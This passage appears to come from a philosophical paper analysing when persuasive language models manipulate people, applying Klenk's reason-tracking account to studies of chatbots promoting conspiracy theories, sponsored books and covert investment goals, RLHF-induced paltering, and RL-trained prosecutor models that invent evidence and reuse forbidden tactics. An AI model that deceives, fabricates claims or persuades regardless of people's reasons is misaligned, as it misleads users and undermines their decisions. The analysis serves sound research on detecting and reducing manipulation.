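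When Marta had both a commission and a concern for her client, and either would have been enough, it was hard to know which had moved her. The model is easier to test, because a tester can delete the bank's instructions, rerun the same conversation many times, and see whether the recommendation changes. The tester can't delete the training, but could compare the model with one trained on different rewards. These comparisons are better evidence of what produced the reply than the model's written reasoning, which may be incomplete.

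Each party to the arrangement can be judged separately. If a manager orders his staff to recommend fixed rates to everyone and Marta ignores him, he has tried to manipulate her clients and she has not. Klenk allowed for something similar in 2020, when he wrote that the creators of software may be using it as their own method of influence, so that there could be "multi-layered accounts of manipulation". The outcome version already gives a clear answer about the bank, because people wrote the instructions for a purpose. We need the functional reading only when we ask about the model's own contribution.

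### Klenk's research agenda

Klenk's 2024 paper sets out what researchers would need to know to design generative AI that does not manipulate people. He follows the design for values approach, which starts from a moral aim and works towards concrete technical requirements. Designers are meant to go through its conceptual, empirical and design stages repeatedly.

At the conceptual stage, Klenk asks how to identify manipulation reliably, how to align systems with the answer, and when and why manipulation is bad. In one of his examples, a health assistant looks at a user's recent purchases and says, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal". Designers need a theory to decide whether this is manipulation, and different theories lead to different products. If manipulation is hidden influence, the company could fix the problem with a notice explaining how the assistant works. Klenk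 objects that this shifts the burden of protection onto users. On his own view, the notice would change nothing, since the assistant would still shame people because shaming is effective.

He warns that his own view might imply that generative AI is "necessarily manipulative", which would blur the line between legitimate and illegitimate uses. The worry comes from an argument he otherwise likes, which compares language models to Frankfurt's bullshitters, who are indifferent to truth. He counts it as an advantage of the indifference view that it captures this similarity. But if a model only predicts text, its function is never to reveal reasons.

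However, the function of a model that only predicts text is to continue a passage as the training data would, not to change what a reader does or believes, so the model is closer to the ordinary thermostat than to the casino's. Manipulation becomes a question once someone gives the model a function that involves affecting people. In 2024, Klenk thought the leading applications could not yet adjust their output to goals other than predicting text, and he expected later ones to pursue effective influence. Researchers have since trained models to persuade, and these need a different verdict from models that only predict text.

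If everything a model trained on ratings does is a means to a high rating, then it never reveals reasons as an end in itself. The strict version of Klenk's view would therefore make every such model manipulative, however informative it was. That is a reason to use his weaker test, which depends on whether revealing reasons was decisive in the choice of method.

Klenk compares the method someone chose with the one they would have chosen if they had aimed to reveal reasons. A tester can come close to making this comparison with a language model by repeating a question with an added instruction to aim to reveal reasons. But two replies from one model often differ in length and wording by chance, so someone would have to judge whether the original reply revealed less.

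The empirical questions concern what people count as manipulation. Klenk knew of only one group of studies that addressed this directly, in which Magda Osman and Christos Bechlivanidis found that judgments of how serious manipulation is vary with the context. *Manipulation and the ethics of generative AI*, Lafuente Alcazar and Dokkum's interview with Klenk, describes a project to build an AI assistant that gives lifestyle advice to couples who want a child. The researchers are asking such couples for their views on manipulation. Klenk does not think users' opinions should settle the matter, because a system might persuade them that its own tactics were acceptable.

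The same difficulty affects the design stage. Developers could ask people to label replies as more or less manipulative and train a model on the labels. Klenk points out that users have a questionable record of spotting manipulation and their judgments sometimes differ strikingly from philosophers' theories. On his view, labellers who see only the finished reply have a further problem, because the bank's advice to the woman who was staying in her house would look the same to them whatever had produced it.

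## Do language models optimized to persuade track people's reasons?

The tracking conditional is much easier to test on a language model than on a person. The inspector needed pairs of actors to find out what Colin would have told a different client, but a researcher can rerun a model with one fact changed, or with the same facts and an instruction to argue for the other side, and no run affects the next.

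Several research groups have run experiments of this kind, mostly for other purposes. Many studied persuasion-optimized models, which are language models trained, selected or prompted to change people's attitudes or behaviour as much as possible.

### Reversing the facts and reversing the side

For the bank's model, reversing the facts means replacing the customer who was staying in her house with one who is about to sell. Reversing the side means keeping the first customer and telling the model to argue against fixing. If it argues against fixing as firmly as it argued for it, its advice depends on its instructions and not on her circumstances. Her reasons can't favour both fixing and not fixing, so in at least one of the two runs the model pushes her towards something her reasons don't support.

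The side-swapping test is useful when a tester can't reverse the facts. She can invent a customer who is about to sell, but she can't change whether the moon landing happened, so she can only have the model argue that it was faked and then that it wasn't. The drawback is that her instruction replaces whatever would otherwise have guided the model. A model that argues for either side on request may still track people's reasons when nobody tells it what to conclude, so the test reveals more about the model itself when the model disobeys.

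Klenk suggested using a causal model to look for manipulation, but he did not build one. A causal model consists of variables, arrows that show which variables depend on which, and a rule for each dependence. To find out what would have happened in other circumstances, an investigator sets one variable and works out the rest from the rules. For Nora, who flatters her clients into signing, the variables might be the client's plans, the methods open to Nora, the method she picks and the client's decision. The investigator would add to Nora's options a method that reveals reasons to the client, then work out whether she would still choose flattery. This would require guessing the rule that connects her options to her choices, but with a language model the investigator can offer the options and see what it picks.

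Such a model would still not distinguish the trickster with the rational voters from an honest candidate. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a definition of intention that might separate the two. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would be content to act differently were that outcome guaranteed. In the paper's example, one player always defends, even when weak, because the other attacks only if the first retreats. If the first player were sure not to be attacked, it would retreat when weak, so it defends in order to prevent an attack. Similarly, the trickster would stop giving arguments if his votes were guaranteed, whereas an honest candidate might go on explaining her policies. But a busy doctor might also skip explaining a drug to a patient who was certain to take it, and she isn't manipulating the patients to whom she does explain it. So the test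 can identify the purpose of an explanation without quite settling whether the explanation is manipulative.

### The same model on both sides of a conspiracy theory

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran a side-swapping test with 3,996 Americans across four studies. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed, at random, to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again.

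The first study used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, and the second used the standard version. In the third study, the researchers told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth study used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model | Average rise in belief when told to argue for the theory | Average fall when told to argue against it | How often it argued for the theory when told to |
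|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 97% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 97% |
| GPT-4o told to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 94% |

An automated fact-check rated 91% of the participants' theories false and only 2% true. Most of the people a chatbot tried to convert therefore had no good reason to believe what it told them. Their actual reasons already failed to support the outcome, so there is no need to consider other circumstances. Standard GPT-4o took its assigned side in 99% of conversations when that side was against the theory and in 97% when it was for it. On the numerical measure for advisers, that is a difference of 0.02, about the same as for an adviser who ignores his clients' reasons altogether.

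GPT-4o failed the test because the researchers told it what to argue. They wanted to learn something useful, and they used a second conversation to correct the chatbot's false claims. If a propagandist had chosen the side instead, most of the blame would be his. A jury knows that a barrister argues for whichever side she is given, but participants in the first study rated the chatbot that promoted the theory about as unbiased as the one that argued against it. They also thought the chatbot promoting the theory made stronger arguments.

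The trickster has to use good arguments because his voters ignore bad ones. These participants were a weaker check on GPT-4o, which on average moved them about as far towards a false theory as away from one. But they did discriminate somewhat between the cases for and against a theory. In the first study, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In the fourth, arguing against a theory had a large effect on what people said they would post about it online, and arguing for it had little.

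In the fourth study, GPT-5.2 promoted a theory in only 21.4% of the conversations where researchers told it to. In 62.5% it argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points on average. This looks like Marta ignoring a manager who orders her to recommend fixed rates to everyone. But the model might equally be responding to the kind of claim rather than the evidence, if its training discouraged it from endorsing anything that sounds like a conspiracy theory. Testing it on theories that turned out to be true, such as the Watergate cover-up, could distinguish these possibilities. If GPT-5.2 argued against those too, it would be responding to the kind of claim. The study can't settle this because only 2% of the participants' theories were rated true.

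### Sponsored books and covert goals

A seller can use a persuasive model to promote a product regardless of its merits. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book to keep from a real catalogue. Some used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot running on one of five models. The researchers had randomly chosen a fifth of the books to be sponsored, so sponsorship had no connection with whether a book was good or suited the reader.

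When sponsored books appeared near the top of the search results, 22.4% of participants picked one, about the rate expected by chance. When the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% picked one. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did, and few noticed any steering.

This is close to Colin's situation, including what makes his case hard to judge. Participants could exchange their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others. The chatbot may have looked for a sponsored book that the reader would enjoy, in which case it tracked her reasons within limits set by the sponsor. Colin can't do this because he has only one deal to sell.

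The researchers also tried the remedy of a notice on the desk, warning one group that the chatbot would promote some products and labelling those products "Sponsored". In this group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, not significantly fewer than without the warning. The warning did not change why the chatbot recommended a book, just as a notice from the health assistant would not change why it shames its users.

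After revealing everything, the researchers offered the dollar again. The share of participants who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in every group the chatbot had tried to persuade, even the one that had seen the labels, but hardly at all in the search group. Some of this drop may be annoyance, but it may also be sensible, because a recommendation is evidence that a book will suit the reader, and these participants had just learned that the recommendation they got was poor evidence.

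Developers tend to test their models for manipulative wording instead. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with participants while pursuing a covert goal, such as getting them to put more money into the riskier of two funds. The researchers told it to use particular manipulative tactics in one condition, and in another gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that favoured one option.

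A second language model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked for them and in 8.8% when they hadn't. In the policy conversations, the model persuaded people better than the cards did whether or not the researchers had asked for the tactics, with no significant difference between the two conditions. Across the whole study, how often the model used the tactics did not consistently predict how well it persuaded.

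Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that circumvents or degrades people's ability to reason, and counting tactics makes sense for that definition. But the counts reveal little about whether a model tracks people's reasons. The researchers assigned the goal without regard to who the participant was, so the model would have recommended the riskier fund to both a student and a pensioner about to retire, even in replies that contained no guilt, fear or urgency. On the means version, the instructions do make a difference. A model told to frighten people uses fear for its effect, while one told not to deceive is more like a barrister who picks the best honest points for her side.

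### An index of indifference to truth

In all these experiments, someone told the model what to promote. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) kept the instructions neutral and changed the facts instead, which tests the tracking conditional more directly. Its models worked as shopping assistants meant to help customers find what they wanted. Customers could see only the prices, while the assistant could also see product information. For each of 1,200 scenarios, the researchers prepared three versions, in which the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or the assistant had no information either way.

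They compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of training that rewards replies people rate highly. Here the training rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b, a small model, said that the cheapest product had the feature.

| What the assistant's information showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
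| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Someone who wants a phone with 5G has much less reason to buy one without it. If we treat the assistant's claim as a recommendation, its score on the numerical measure fell from about 0.76 (0.875 − 0.118) before training to about 0.30 (0.978 − 0.679) afterwards. Training on satisfaction had made the assistant's advice depend less on the customer's reasons. Nobody had told it to sell the cheapest phone, so in this case the developer's choice of reward is to blame and not an operator's instructions.

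A model might also give worse information because training has muddled its knowledge. To check this, Liang and colleagues devised the Bullshit Index, named after Frankfurt's sense of the word. For each statement, they ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the probability *p* that it assigns to the statement being true. They also record whether the model claims in conversation that the statement is true (*y* = 1) or false (*y* = 0). The index is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y*:

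*r* = (average *p* when *y* = 1 − average *p* when *y* = 0) ÷ σ × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

Here σ is the standard deviation of *p*, and *q* is the share of statements that the model claims are true.

Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, so that σ is about 0.35. If it claims that the first two are true and the others false, the averages are 0.85 and 0.15, *r* is about 0.99 and the index is about 0.01. If it claims that only the first and third are true, the averages are 0.55 and 0.45, *r* is about 0.14 and the index is about 0.86. A liar who always claims the opposite of what he believes has an *r* of about −0.99, so his index is also about 0.01. That fits Frankfurt's view that liars, unlike bullshitters, pay attention to the truth. Training raised the index by 0.285. The researchers concluded that the models had become less committed to reporting what they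 knew, rather than confused about the products.

The index measures indifference to truth, which is not the same as indifference to someone's reasons. If Colin were a model, he would score well, because everything he tells his clients is true and he believes it, but he ignores whether it matters to them. The formula is also undefined for a model that says "true" every time, which would be the most indifferent model of all, because there is no second average to compare.

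The gap between truth and reasons also appeared in the shopping results. Liang and colleagues estimated how much different kinds of misleading talk harmed people's purchases. Before training, unsupported claims did about as much damage as paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. After training, the damage from paltering had nearly doubled, while the damage from unsupported claims had hardly changed. An assistant palters if it answers a question about battery life by praising the camera. It believes what it says about the camera, so the index would not detect any indifference to truth. However, human judges agreed only slightly about which replies contained these kinds of talk, and the researchers relied on a language model that mostly matched the majority view.

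### Choosing whatever moves people most

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these persuasion studies, with 76,977 British participants. The researchers had 19 language models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues, in conversations averaging nine minutes. They tried larger models, extra training, information about the participant and eight rhetorical strategies, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims.

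Telling a model to provide facts and evidence shifted opinions more than any other strategy, by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. But this instruction often made the model's claims less accurate. With it, 62% of the claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies.

One of the training methods comes close to a working model of Klenk's manipulator. The researchers trained a program on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. A language model then wrote at least twelve possible replies at each turn, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. With many systems it is hard to say why a particular reply was given, but here the researchers wrote the selection rule, and revealing reasons is not part of it. Some of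 the possible replies may be honest explanations, but one would be shown only if it had the highest predicted effect.

For the open-source models, choosing every reply for its effect on the reader raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by only 2.2 percentage points. A fact-checker who read the conversations would hardly notice the difference, so checking accuracy is a poor way to detect indifference to reasons.

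Inaccuracy also doesn't establish that a model is indifferent to the truth. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. False claims seem to have been mostly a by-product of asking for a lot of facts. Similarly, in Costello and colleagues' fourth study, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in conspiracy theories more than Gemini 3 Pro did, although 41% of the claims it made when promoting them were false, compared with 89% of Gemini's. A well-meaning person who had to produce twenty facts in nine minutes would also get some of them wrong. To tell her from a bullshitter, we would have to know whether she believed them, which Liang and colleagues tried to find out about their models.

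Models that knew a participant's views, and sometimes their age and politics, were only 0.4 points more persuasive than models without this information. Models seem able to do nearly as well with arguments that would suit anyone. Even if a model did use such information, that would not show that it was tracking people's reasons, since Colin can use a client's plans to decide which pitch to give her.

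Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with people in 18,978 conversations. The models beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points and professional fundraisers by 5.9. This seems to be mainly because the models write faster. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Across the groups of humans and models, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up.

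The debaters also fail the tracking conditional. They argued for assigned positions and earned bonuses for changing people's minds. They had also voted for the issues on which they expected to be most persuasive, much as Candidate Green chose her platform based on the polls. Any problem with this way of influencing people is therefore not unique to machines.

The researchers mention three possible explanations for why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add some weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people may treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. This matters for the means version because a method reveals reasons only if people respond to the reasons themselves. If either of the first two explanations is right, a list of true claims can do that. If the third is right, people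 are responding to the length of the list, so even a completely accurate list would work on them much as flattery works on Nora's clients. The study doesn't show which explanation is right. Most of the effect had gone ten months later, which might suggest that participants never really took in the arguments, but people also forget good reasons.

### Would rewarding accuracy restore tracking?

The obvious remedy is to reward models for telling the truth as well as for persuading. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, tested several such remedies on trials held at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. A small language model played the prosecutor and had to rely on a fixed list of evidence. A larger model played the juror and reported how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor's reward was the change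 in the juror's probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

In one case, Francis Smith had killed Thomas Millwood during a ghost scare in Hammersmith in 1804. The evidence described rumours of a phantom and a warning to Millwood about his white clothes. The prosecutor told the juror that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing, a claim that was not in the evidence.

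Training made such inventions much more common. The smaller of the two main models made about one per trial before training and more than six after. When a juror started with a 10% probability of convicting, the model raised it by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. The trained model therefore brought the juror to an average of 96%, so the juror can have ended below 50% in at most 8% of trials. The strength of the evidence against these defendants surely varied more than that. A prosecutor who got this result from almost any set of evidence would not be following the jurors' reasons, even if he never made anything up.

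Some of the inventions look like honest mistakes, because the models, when asked whether claims they had invented were true of the case, sometimes answered yes. That might make them more like Lena, who believed in her migraine diet. But the models got worse at recognizing inventions as training went on, so the reward for persuasion partly caused their ignorance. In this respect they are closer to Grant, the supplement seller who left the trial results unopened.

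The researchers gave some models additional training in spotting invented evidence. These models became almost perfect at it, but they used misleading or coercive tactics about as often as before. Models that had a list of forbidden tactics also soon went back to using them during training, sometimes after reasoning that showed they knew the tactics were forbidden. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports a similar result for models trained to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

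Penalties worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from a model's reward for each kind of forbidden tactic it used in a trial, which more than halved the number of kinds used. These models were also less persuasive than those trained without penalties. But a forbidden tactic can still increase the reward. A prosecutor who expects an invented witness to raise the juror's probability of convicting by 40 percentage points still gains by inventing one, because 0.4 is more than 0.3. The penalty also applies to each kind of tactic, not each use, so inventing a second witness adds no further penalty.

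A stricter penalty could presumably eliminate the inventions, but the prosecutor would still argue for conviction in every case. Suppose three facts in the evidence point to guilt and five point to innocence. A truthful prosecutor presents only the three. If the researchers had assigned him to the defense, he would present only the five and be just as truthful. Accuracy limits what he can say, but his assignment still determines what he tries to get the juror to believe, and true claims are now his best means of persuasion.

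Under the truthfulness instruction in Costello and colleagues' third study, GPT-4o made few false claims but still raised belief in conspiracy theories, apparently by paltering. A better result was that in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not do so. Often it began to set out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and these participants' belief fell by 14 points on average. Its score on the numerical measure rose from 0.02 to about 0.14. GPT-4o probably failed to promote some theories because so few facts support them that a truthful advocate runs out of things to say. On a question such as whether to raise a tax, many true points support each side, so requiring accuracy would probably not change which side the model took.

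A reward could instead depend on whether people end up believing what their reasons support. Suppose the prosecutor's reward is 1 − (*μ* − *v*)², where *μ* is the juror's final probability of convicting and *v* is 1 if the evidence justifies conviction and 0 if it doesn't. In a trial with weak evidence, *v* is 0, so the prosecutor would earn about 0.08 for raising the juror's probability to 96%, 0.75 for leaving it at 50%, and 0.99 for explaining that the case is weak and lowering it to 10%. Reversing the facts would now reverse what the prosecutor argues, as the outcome version requires. The means version would still need the penalties, because a prosecutor could frighten a juror into the right verdict.

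The difficulty is that someone has to supply *v*. In an old trial with a fixed list of evidence, a panel of lawyers might agree on it. On a political question there is no such panel, and the model would learn to lead people towards whatever its developers thought their reasons supported. Mortgages are easier, because a client's plans and finances largely settle whether she should fix her rate. But this reward would partly train the model to talk unsuitable clients out of fixing, and Colin's bank would lose those sales.
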